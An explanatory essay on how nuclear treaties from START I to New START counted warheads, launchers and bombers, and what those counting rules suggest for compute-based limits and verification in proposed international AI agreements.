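START II kept strict physical rules for heavy missiles. Russia would have had to destroy every SS-18 or use it to launch objects into space or the upper atmosphere. It could have kept up to 90 of the silos for smaller missiles, but only after pouring five metres of concrete into each one and fitting a ring too narrow for an SS-18.

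The treaty also banned all other land-based missiles with more than one attributed warhead, but some could have stayed in service largely unchanged with a declared load of one. The United States could have kept 500 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each and their three-warhead platforms intact, leaving 1,000 empty places. Russia could have kept 105 SS-19s with five empty places each, or 525 in all.

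### The Moscow Treaty: a limit without a definition

Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002. It required each side to have between 1,700 and 2,200 "strategic nuclear warheads" by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was to expire. The text, which is fewer than 500 words long, does not define a strategic nuclear warhead.

The United States counted what it called "operationally deployed" warheads. According to the Arms Control Association, these were the warheads on missiles in service, plus weapons on bombers or stored at bomber bases, except for some spares. The count excluded missile submarines in overhaul, as well as launchers and bombers with conventional missions. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the American total would have been nearly 4,000 if it had included the weapons those systems could carry.

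Russia had instead proposed rules like those of START I, and according to some reports it wanted every missile to count as carrying the most warheads it could, with no reduction for downloading. Either side could then have lowered its total only by destroying missiles, launchers and bombers. This would have dealt with Russia's worry about stored American warheads, because a warhead in storage is much less useful without a missile to put it on.

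Russia seems to have given way in early May 2002, when it became clear that the United States would sign nothing else. It did not adopt the American definition as its own, and it never said publicly which warheads it was counting. As late as January 2010, NTI's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)* gave only an estimate by outside experts of close to 2,600 deployed Russian warheads.

Without a shared definition, neither side could easily accuse the other of breaking the limit. The Moscow Treaty also had no inspections of its own, so the two governments relied on START I's, which did not establish how many warheads a missile really carried. START I expired three years before the Moscow Treaty's limit was due to apply. Secretary of State Colin Powell told senators that the Moscow Treaty "will allow you to have as many warheads as you want," since it did not limit those in storage.

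Under the American definition, bombs in bunkers at bomber bases counted but those in central depots did not, so the Air Force moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles away from the bases, as Kristensen wrote in March 2010. Each weapon moved lowered the American total by one, though it still existed and a bomber could still carry it.

### New START: the warheads on each missile

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Each side had seven years to reach three limits, which the Congressional Research Service lists as:

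- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed missiles and nuclear bombers;
- 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and nuclear bombers.

Under Article III of New START, a deployed missile's warhead count is "the number of reentry vehicles emplaced" on it, and each deployed heavy bomber counts as one warhead. A Trident II carrying four warheads therefore counts as four, and another on the same submarine carrying five counts as five.

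New START made several parts of START I unnecessary. Negotiators no longer had to decide when an altered missile became a new type, because each missile counted at its real load whatever its type. The RS-24, whose classification had caused much argument in 2007, would count as the number of warheads on it. The two sides also had less need for each other's flight-test data, and Pifer reports that New START required them to leave unencrypted the signals from only five tests a year. Russia had resisted even that, because it was testing new missiles and the United States was not.

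As under START I, conventional warheads on long-range missiles counted too, so inspectors did not have to tell them from nuclear ones.

#### How inspectors could count real loads

Under START I, a Trident II with five reentry vehicles would have passed inspection, because its attributed number was eight. New START required the owner to declare how many reentry vehicles each missile carried, and inspectors could open a missile to check the number. If the owner had declared four and the inspectors found five, the declaration was false, even though the missile had room for eight.

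Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Suppose a country with 600 missiles secretly put one extra warhead on each of 100 of them. If all ten inspections went to missiles, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − (500/600)^10 = 84 percent

The country would have gained 100 warheads, or 6 percent of the limit, and faced an 84 percent chance of discovery within a year. Discovery is likely because a false declaration about any missile is a violation that an inspector can see. Both militaries also had fifteen years of practice under START I in opening missiles to show how many reentry vehicles were there without revealing the vehicles' design.

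#### Launchers without missiles

New START also changed how empty launchers were counted. A silo or submarine tube without a missile became "non-deployed", which meant it counted towards the limit of 800 but added no warheads. When a Trident submarine went into a long overhaul, the Navy removed its missiles, and its 24 tubes added nothing to the warhead count until they were loaded again. The four submarines converted to carry conventional cruise missiles and the bombers converted to purely conventional roles were removed from the launcher count, subject to inspection.

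The State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* for March 2012 lists 95 empty tubes out of 336. START I would have counted them as 95 × 8 = 760 warheads. The same data list 51 empty Peacekeeper silos, which had caused the dispute over paper conversions in 2008. New START counted an empty silo as zero warheads whatever missile type it had been built for, so nobody had a reason to relabel them.

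### Why bombers counted as one

The method used for missiles does not work for bombers, because their weapons are normally in storage bunkers and inspectors would have to go inside to count them.

American officials cited by Kristensen said the United States wanted to count the real number of bomber weapons, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bases. The two sides settled on counting one warhead per bomber. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the treaty also gave each bomber its own identification number, so inspectors could at least track the aircraft.

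Because of Russia's refusal, the negotiators fell back on an agreed number, but they could have chosen a higher one. Kristensen asked why they had not chosen 10, as in START I, or 12, roughly the middle of the range that American and Russian bombers could carry. When a reporter put the question to Ellen Tauscher, the State Department official in charge of arms control, she said she would rather talk about why the treaty was important. START II had already offered a way to count bombers by their equipment, which did not require entering bunkers.

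A low count for bomber weapons suited both governments. The United States had about 500 weapons for its bombers, and counting them would have meant removing several hundred more warheads from its missiles. By Kristensen's figures, the rule left more Russian weapons uncounted. Russia may also have preferred that the United States not remove more warheads from its submarine missiles, since the Navy could have put them back later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) suggests another motive, that Russia may not have regarded weapons stored at bomber bases as deployed.

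### One force under different rules

This table shows how much the count of the American force in January 2009 depends on the rules used. The START I figures are official. The others use Norris and Kristensen's estimates of the warheads on missiles and the weapons at bomber bases, and their count of 60 operational bombers.

| | START I | Moscow Treaty, American definition | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
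| Land-based missiles | 1,250 | 550 | 550 |
| Submarine missiles | 3,264 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Bombers | 1,062 | 500 | 60 |
| **Total** | **5,576** | **2,202** | **1,762** |

By July the START I total was 5,916, mainly because of the relabelled Peacekeeper silos, while the number of deployed warheads had fallen slightly. The whole difference between 5,916 and 1,762 comes from the counting rules and a change of paperwork, so it doesn't mean that the United States had given up 70 percent of its warheads.

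START I's overcount accounts for the first 3,374 warheads of the difference, and the switch to New START removes another 440, all on bombers.

START II's bomber rule would have raised the total. Counting the 94 cruise-missile B-52s at 20 weapons each and the 19 B-2s at 16 adds 940 and 285 to the START I total, bringing it to about 6,800. The Congressional Research Service did a similar calculation for July 2009 and got more than 7,000. The United States could have lowered that figure a lot by using START II's generous downloading rules, so the total would have depended partly on how much downloading credit it claimed.

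The New START figure of 1,762 is probably a little low. Norris and Kristensen counted only operational bombers, but the official data for March 2012 list 122 deployed bombers, including 36 B-52Gs, a model the Air Force had retired long before. Counting all 122 would raise the total to 1,824. In March 2010, Kristensen estimated a New START count of about 1,650 for a force that had shrunk to about 2,100 deployed warheads.

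### The dispute over the 30 percent cut

The White House said that New START's limit of 1,550 was 74 percent below START I's limit and 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's. Both figures are correct as comparisons between limits, but each treaty counted warheads differently, so the percentages do not show how many weapons either side would remove.

Kristensen called the bomber rule "fake" and wrote that the treaty lowered the limit but not the number of warheads. He estimated that the rule would leave out about 450 American weapons and 860 Russian ones. The total, about 1,310, was more than all the other nuclear-armed states had at the time. The 22 nuclear B-52s at one American base would count as 22 weapons even if the base stored hundreds. Because New START had no separate limit for missiles, each side could use the room the bomber rule left under the overall limit to put more warheads on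 missiles, which are faster than bombers.

New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, a critique from the opposing side, made the same point. It noted that the Moscow Treaty had set a range, and that a country already at the bottom of that range would have to remove only 150 warheads to meet New START's limit. Because of the bomber rule, the country might not have to remove any.

The possible comparisons for the United States give these results:

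| From | To | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| START I limit, 6,000 | 1,550 | 74% |
| Top of the Moscow Treaty range, 2,200 | 1,550 | 30% |
| Bottom of the Moscow Treaty range, 1,700 | 1,550 | 9% |
| January 2009 force by New START's rules, 1,762 | 1,550 | 12% |
| January 2009 force with its bomber weapons, 2,202 | 1,990 | 10% |

The last row assumes that the United States would use its full allowance and keep the same bombers. With 60 bombers, it would have 1,490 warheads left for missiles, and adding the 500 bomber weapons gives 1,990. Only the last two rows use the same definition, and comparing them suggests a real cut of about a tenth, a third of the advertised cut.

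The rule would even have allowed an increase. If the United States had moved enough weapons back to the bases to fill those 60 bombers, it would have had 2,626 weapons (1,490 + 1,136), well above the Moscow Treaty's limit, but the total under the rule would still have been 1,550.

Defenders of the treaty answered that critics were using the word "deployed" too broadly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that the bombers carried no nuclear weapons on an ordinary day, so counting each one as one warhead might overstate the number deployed. It accepted that the rule undercounts if weapons at bomber bases are included. It also doubted that Russia would gain an advantage, because American satellites could count the Russian bombers, the United States had learned from fifteen years of START I what those bombers could carry, and it had more nuclear-capable bombers than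 Russia.

This is a fair defence of the rule but not of the claimed 30 percent cut. The American total of about 2,200 under the Moscow Treaty included weapons stored at bomber bases. If those weapons are not deployed, they must also be subtracted from the starting figure, which leaves about 1,700 warheads on missiles and a far smaller reduction. Kristensen supported New START, mainly because it extended inspections, but thought its supporters should not oversell the cuts.

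### The room that disappeared from the total

Type attribution had made totals too high, but it also gave some indication of how many warheads a country could add. New START's totals don't, because a Trident II with four warheads and room for eight counts the same as a missile that can carry only four.

The official American data for March 2019, from the State Department, make it possible to work out how much room the new total left out. The United States had 1,365 warheads by New START's rules. Of these, 49 were bombers, so there were 1,316 warheads on 398 Minuteman IIIs and 209 Trident IIs. At START I's original numbers, three and eight, those missiles had room for:

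398 × 3 + 209 × 8 = 2,866 warheads

The difference is 1,550, which happens to equal the treaty's limit. The United States could in principle have more than doubled the warheads on its missiles without deploying another missile. It also had 71 empty submarine tubes and 56 empty silos, with room for another 736 warheads, and, on paper, more than enough spare missiles to fill them.

| American missiles, March 2019 | Warheads |
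|---|---|
| New START count | 1,316 |
| Deployed missiles filled to START I's numbers | 2,866 |
| Empty launchers filled as well | 3,602 |

These figures are the most warheads the launchers could hold, and the real number would depend on having suitable warheads and mountings and enough crews to fit them. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) gives the whole American stockpile as 3,748 warheads in September 2023, including bomber weapons and short-range bombs. Filling every launcher would have taken almost all of it. Pifer gave a more practical estimate in 2010, writing that the United States could go from 1,550 deployed warheads to perhaps more than 3,000 "within a matter of months".

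He considered this an advantage because it gave the United States a way to respond if Russia cheated. To Russia, it looked like a threat that the treaty's total did not show. Kristensen thought Russia's deployed missiles were already loaded nearly to capacity, so two countries with equal totals of 1,550 would have had very unequal forces a year after the treaty ended.

Only New START's limits on launchers restrained this. A country with fewer missiles has fewer places to add warheads, and in 2009 Russia proposed a limit of 500 launchers. The United States wanted to keep most of its missiles and carry fewer warheads on each, and the final limits of 700 deployed and 800 total launchers and bombers let it do so. In March 2019 the United States had 800 launchers and bombers, including the empty ones.

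Counting the warheads actually loaded on missiles was still a reasonable choice, because New START's total for missiles was close to the real number as long as inspectors could keep checking it. However, the total described the force only on the day of the count.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits American or Russian long-range nuclear weapons. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but that period ended in August without a new agreement.

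Russia says it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that President Trump turned the offer down, while Lewis says that Washington never formally answered it. Either way, the United States has made no matching promise. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China and that Russia and the United States were not holding talks.

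Russian officials have blamed the end of New START on the American capacity to add warheads, or something close to it. *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, said the treaty had lapsed because Washington was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". In September the Kremlin's spokesman said arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

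Outsiders cannot easily tell whether either country has added warheads since February. The last totals the two countries exchanged describe their forces on 1 September 2022, and without inspections neither can look inside the other's missiles. In November 2026, Lewis treated the loading of extra American warheads as an eventual result of China's growing arsenal, which suggests that he did not think it had begun on a large scale.

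On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no limits or steps towards them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump spoke that week about whole stockpiles and how hard it would be for a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half. A limit on stockpiles would cover the stored warheads that every treaty since START I has left out, but verifying it would require inspections that go beyond any China has accepted.

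In the Arms Control Association article, Daryl Kimball proposes that the three countries, with Britain and France, freeze the size of their forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. This would directly address the problem of spare room. Satellites can check the number of missiles but not how many warheads they carry, so for now the countries would have to trust each other not to add any.

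Lewis would give up counting warheads altogether. He proposes that the United States, Russia and China each promise to have no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, New START's old limit. All three are already below it, and satellites can do the counting:

| Deployed | United States, 2022 | Russia, 2022 | China, 2025 | China, with no launcher empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 396 | 310 | 400 | 550 |
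| Submarine missiles | 220 | about 160 | up to 72 | up to 72 |
| Heavy bombers | 43 | up to 70 | about 20 | about 20 |
| **Total** | **659** | **540** | **about 492** | **about 642** |

The two Chinese columns differ by 150 launchers that may have no missiles in them, which again raises the question of whether to count empty silos. START I would have counted them, but New START would not. Lewis's limit avoids the question only because China is below 700 by either method. If China keeps building, the three governments will have to agree on which rule applies.

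He presents the idea as a way to buy time, and accepts that it limits launchers and not warheads. The difference is large for the United States. Its 616 missiles in September 2022 could have carried 616 warheads with one on each missile, or 2,948 with three on each Minuteman III and eight on each Trident II. A limit of 700 delivery vehicles would count the missiles the same way in both cases.

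## What to count in agreements on AI

Counting launchers is a compromise made because nobody can check the warheads, and people who want international limits on AI are considering a similar one. They would like to limit what AI systems can do, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that nobody can confidently predict this before a system is trained. The paper's draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore limits the amount of computing used in training.

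Training an AI model sets its parameters, the numbers inside it, using an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. Running the finished model, which is called inference, takes much less computing each time.

### What writers on AI take from arms control

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an early study of the subject, concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that governments managed in nuclear arms control. The preparations are considerable. Engineers would have to find affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited verification system that they could quickly extend.

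Baker takes methods of checking from START I, such as data exchange, on-site inspections and the sharing of missile test data. If the two governments could tell each other where their nuclear bases were, they could probably do the same for data centres. Baker mentions the counting rules in a footnote, describing them as complicated and noting that New START replaced them with direct counts of the warheads on missiles. The footnote leaves out bombers, for which New START still used an agreed number of warheads.

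*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The aim is "compute accounting", in which a country accounts for all large-scale use of its AI chips. Inspectors would check that the country's declarations are true, that the declared uses are within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses or hidden data centres.

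This is closer to the accounting for nuclear material than to START I, and Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also noticed that a country could stay just below the limit in its declared data centres and just below it again in hidden ones, but exceed it overall. They suggest setting the threshold for each part at half the overall one.

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, see New START's inspections, which focused on counting specific hardware, as a precedent for inspecting data centres. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies more heavily on START I, citing it as a precedent for setting limits below current levels, exchanging the locations of sites, and sharing technical data, in this case about the work that chips are doing.

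Scher and colleagues also write that START I's limits required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. That is true of the attributed totals but not of the estimated cut in real American weapons, and even careful readers can confuse the two.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on arms control more generally. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept and did not come from seismology. A limit on computing would be the same kind of judgment.

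These are the parallels that the writers themselves draw. The comparisons with START I's counting rules in what follows are not taken from them.

### The units in laws and proposals

The most common measure is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), used in training. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI, signed in 2025, applies to models above 10^26. These thresholds only determine which models and developers the duties cover, and neither law caps training.

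A second unit is the chip, with different models counted as equivalents of one common type. Scher and colleagues use the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100-equivalent.

US export controls use a third unit, the chip's total processing performance, which multiplies its speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

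**rated performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

For the H100, this gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. Many AI chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the rating stays about the same whichever format the maker quotes.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development. Four set thresholds: those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. All four are drafts by researchers and campaigners, and no government has adopted any.

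| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing sites banned above | Computing sites licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Scher | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 16 H100s |
| Miotti | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 per second (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

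The conversions into H100s use the chip's 16-bit speed. At its 8-bit speed, half as many chips would reach each limit, so a treaty that sets a limit in operations per second also has to specify the number format.

The thresholds in the bans on training differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues chose a low one because they want to stop AI development well before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Daley considers a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would only have to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them.

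### How the draft treaty counts a training run

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed counting rule among these proposals. It defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. This includes the long initial training on large amounts of data, later fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score. Methods that do not change the parameters, such as writing better instructions for a finished model, do not count.

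The developer estimates the total number of operations before starting the run. If the estimate is above 10^22, the developer must also hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

Under the rule on number formats, the total is the number of operations actually performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Without this rule, a developer could have lowered the total by switching to shorter numbers.

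Suppose a developer trains a model on 16 H100s for eight days, using 8-bit numbers and half the chips' top speed. Three possible rules give three totals:

| What counts | Operations |
|---|---|
| Everything the chips could have done in eight days | 2.2 × 10^22 |
| The 8-bit operations they performed | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| The same work converted into 16-bit operations | 0.55 × 10^22 |

The draft uses the middle figure, so this run needs approval, though it would not under the last rule. The first rule is closest to START I's because it counts the hardware as running at full capacity, however much it was actually used.

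The draft treaty does not count the computing that went into models that exist when it takes effect, but it bans any further training run on them above 10^23 operations. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download many of them.

The draft's definitions do not explain when several runs on the same model count as one, whereas California's law adds the operations used in later fine-tuning to those used in the original training. Under the draft, a developer could propose five runs of 9 × 10^22 operations on an old model, each below the ban's threshold. Inspectors would see all five and could refuse them. They would not see runs below 10^22 operations, but it would take more than 100 of those to add up to 10^24.

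#### Models trained on the output of other models

The larger gap concerns training data. A developer can have a big model write text and then train a smaller model on it, which passes on some of the big model's abilities. On a plain reading of the draft, the computing used to write the text does not count, because it does not optimise any model's parameters. Recital 111 of the AI Act, by contrast, lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count towards the total.

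The difference can be large. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and generating text takes about two. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 4 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters:

- training the small model: 6 × 20 billion × 4 trillion = 4.8 × 10^23
- writing the text: 2 × 400 billion × 4 trillion = 3.2 × 10^24
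- both together: 3.7 × 10^24

The small model is below the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 by the first count and at almost four times that threshold by the last. Neither total includes the computing used to train the large model. That computing could arguably be included too, but the same training would then be counted again for every small model that learned from the large one.

### Putting START I's questions to these units

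H100-equivalents and rated performance measure capacity, as START I's attributed warheads did. A chip counts the same whether it is training a model, answering customers' questions or switched off. A count of training operations measures use, as New START's count of the warheads actually on each missile did.

The advantages are also similar. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but to count operations they must find out what the chips have been doing. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring power use and comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. The comparison is hard to make precisely because chips never run at their full rated speed. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s could perform 8.5 × 10^25 16-bit operations at full speed. If inspectors cannot tell whether the chips ran at 40 or 50 percent of that, the uncertainty is 8.5 × 10^24 operations, enough for eight training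 runs at the draft's limit.

The draft treaty combines the two approaches. It requires monitoring of any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, so that nobody can do much unmonitored training. By its estimate, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

#### Unlike chips under one rating

A single rating can hide differences between chips, just as the warhead count hid the difference between one SS-18 and ten small missiles with one warhead each. For example, twelve hypothetical chips, each with a third of the H100's speed and twice its memory (160 gigabytes), would count as four H100s by speed but as 24 by memory.

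The draft requires monitoring for any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory, so these twelve chips would be covered. Scher and colleagues consider speed more important, but added the memory limit to make it harder to spread a banned training run over many small sites. START I's throw-weight limit similarly covered what its warhead count missed.

#### What goes uncounted

The draft treaty exempts small groups of chips for much the same reasons that START I discounted bomber weapons. Finding every group of 16 chips is already difficult, and models trained with 10^22 operations have seemed harmless so far. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

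As with the bombers, the exemption could leave a large total uncounted. A hundred groups of 16 chips would cost about $50 million. If they could work together without any loss of speed, they would reach 10^24 operations in about a week, instead of the two years one group would need. Real groups would take longer because they would lose a lot of time sending data to each other over ordinary internet connections. The treaty would count linked groups as one large group, but inspectors would first have to discover the link.

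Inference is the other large exemption. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, supports it in *The Closing Window* (2026), arguing that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If a dangerous model did exist, governments would have to monitor inference too. That would be much harder than monitoring training, since a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few.

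#### Reversing a reduction

Switching a chip back on is even easier than putting warheads back on a downloaded missile. So where inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to turn them off and lets inspectors keep checking that they are off.

Deleting a model is harder to verify than removing warheads from a missile. START I could give credit for removing warheads because inspectors could look at the missile afterwards. No comparable inspection exists for a deleted model. According to Barnett, the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and a government might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy. It therefore makes more sense to limit training than to count finished models.

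#### Broken and surplus chips

Under the draft, broken, defective and surplus chips count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. A data centre with 1,000 chips, 200 of which have failed, is still registered as having 1,000. This is very close to START I's rule on empty silos. Both rules avoid relying on the owner's word, in this case that a chip no longer works.

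The overcount would do less harm under the draft treaty than under START I, where an empty American silo used up part of a national limit. The draft sets no ceiling on how many chips a country may own, so a broken chip would only bring its owner some extra monitoring. That could change if the treaty's governing council used its power to cap chip production at roughly the number needed to replace ageing chips, because it would then need to know how many registered chips still worked.

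### How much capability a unit of computing buys

A fixed limit on training operations weakens as developers find better methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The range is very wide, and it matters a great deal which end is right. If the factor is g, the amount needed after t years is:

**computing needed = original amount ÷ g^t**

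For a capability that takes 10^24 operations today:

| | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 60 a year |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| Time until 10^22 operations are enough | 4.2 years | less than 14 months |

At 10^22 operations, a developer could train the model on 16 unmonitored H100s in about a week. So the draft's ban might keep a given capability out of reach of anyone with so few chips for four years, or for little more than one. This assumes steady progress. The draft also restricts research on better training methods to slow that progress, but inspectors would find research much harder to check than chips.

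Computing spent on inference further weakens the link between the computing used in training and what a model can do. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they can do more if they run for longer. Daley notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run, so the total for training would not change. If the extra capability takes a great deal of inference, Barnett expects that it might be practical only in large data centres. That would offer some protection, because inspectors would already be watching those centres.

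Warheads also became more accurate, but over decades, and START I ran for fifteen years with its main numbers almost unchanged. A limit on training operations would need revising far more often. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. The United States and China each have a veto on that council. If they disagreed about how fast training methods were improving, the old threshold would return, and better methods would allow increasingly capable models to be trained within it.

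### Chips are not warheads

Long-range missiles have almost no civilian use, so a ceiling on them does little economic harm, but AI chips are mostly commercial equipment. Daley points out that a single data centre may do commercial work, intelligence analysis and military research, and that an inspector who checks one of these may learn about the others. This is a good reason to limit particular uses of chips rather than their total number, even though the total would be easier to count.

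Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material, which gives off radiation that border guards can pick up, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 study of treaty verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the deeper objection that arms control inspectors took physical measurements any trained expert could confirm, while there is no similar way to measure whether an AI system will cause harm. Counting computing power avoids this problem only by measuring something other than harm.

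Countries may also have less reason to cooperate on AI than they did on nuclear weapons. Some nuclear treaties depended partly on both sides accepting rough equality. Daley argues that a country that expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage would have little interest in warning its rival.

Even so, AI chips are easier to count than the alternatives. Baker and colleagues considered accounting for electricity, but it has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space to find. Chips are physical objects, a frontier project needs thousands of them, and few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the memory that goes with them.

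Existing chips are a bigger problem than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 78 percent of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

Finding hidden chips depends on how many are in one place:

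| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | large cooling equipment, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below it. The sample included only four smaller sites, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Even so, a cluster of 16 chips, the draft treaty's limit, is more than 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect, and far harder to find than a missile silo was. Even 100 chips, roughly Miotti's threshold for licensing, would fit in the container.

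Daley concludes that counting the computing used in training is defensible in the near term, but that it will not be a permanent proxy for capability. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing could hold indefinitely. They would use verification mainly to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before many others can afford to build the same capabilities.
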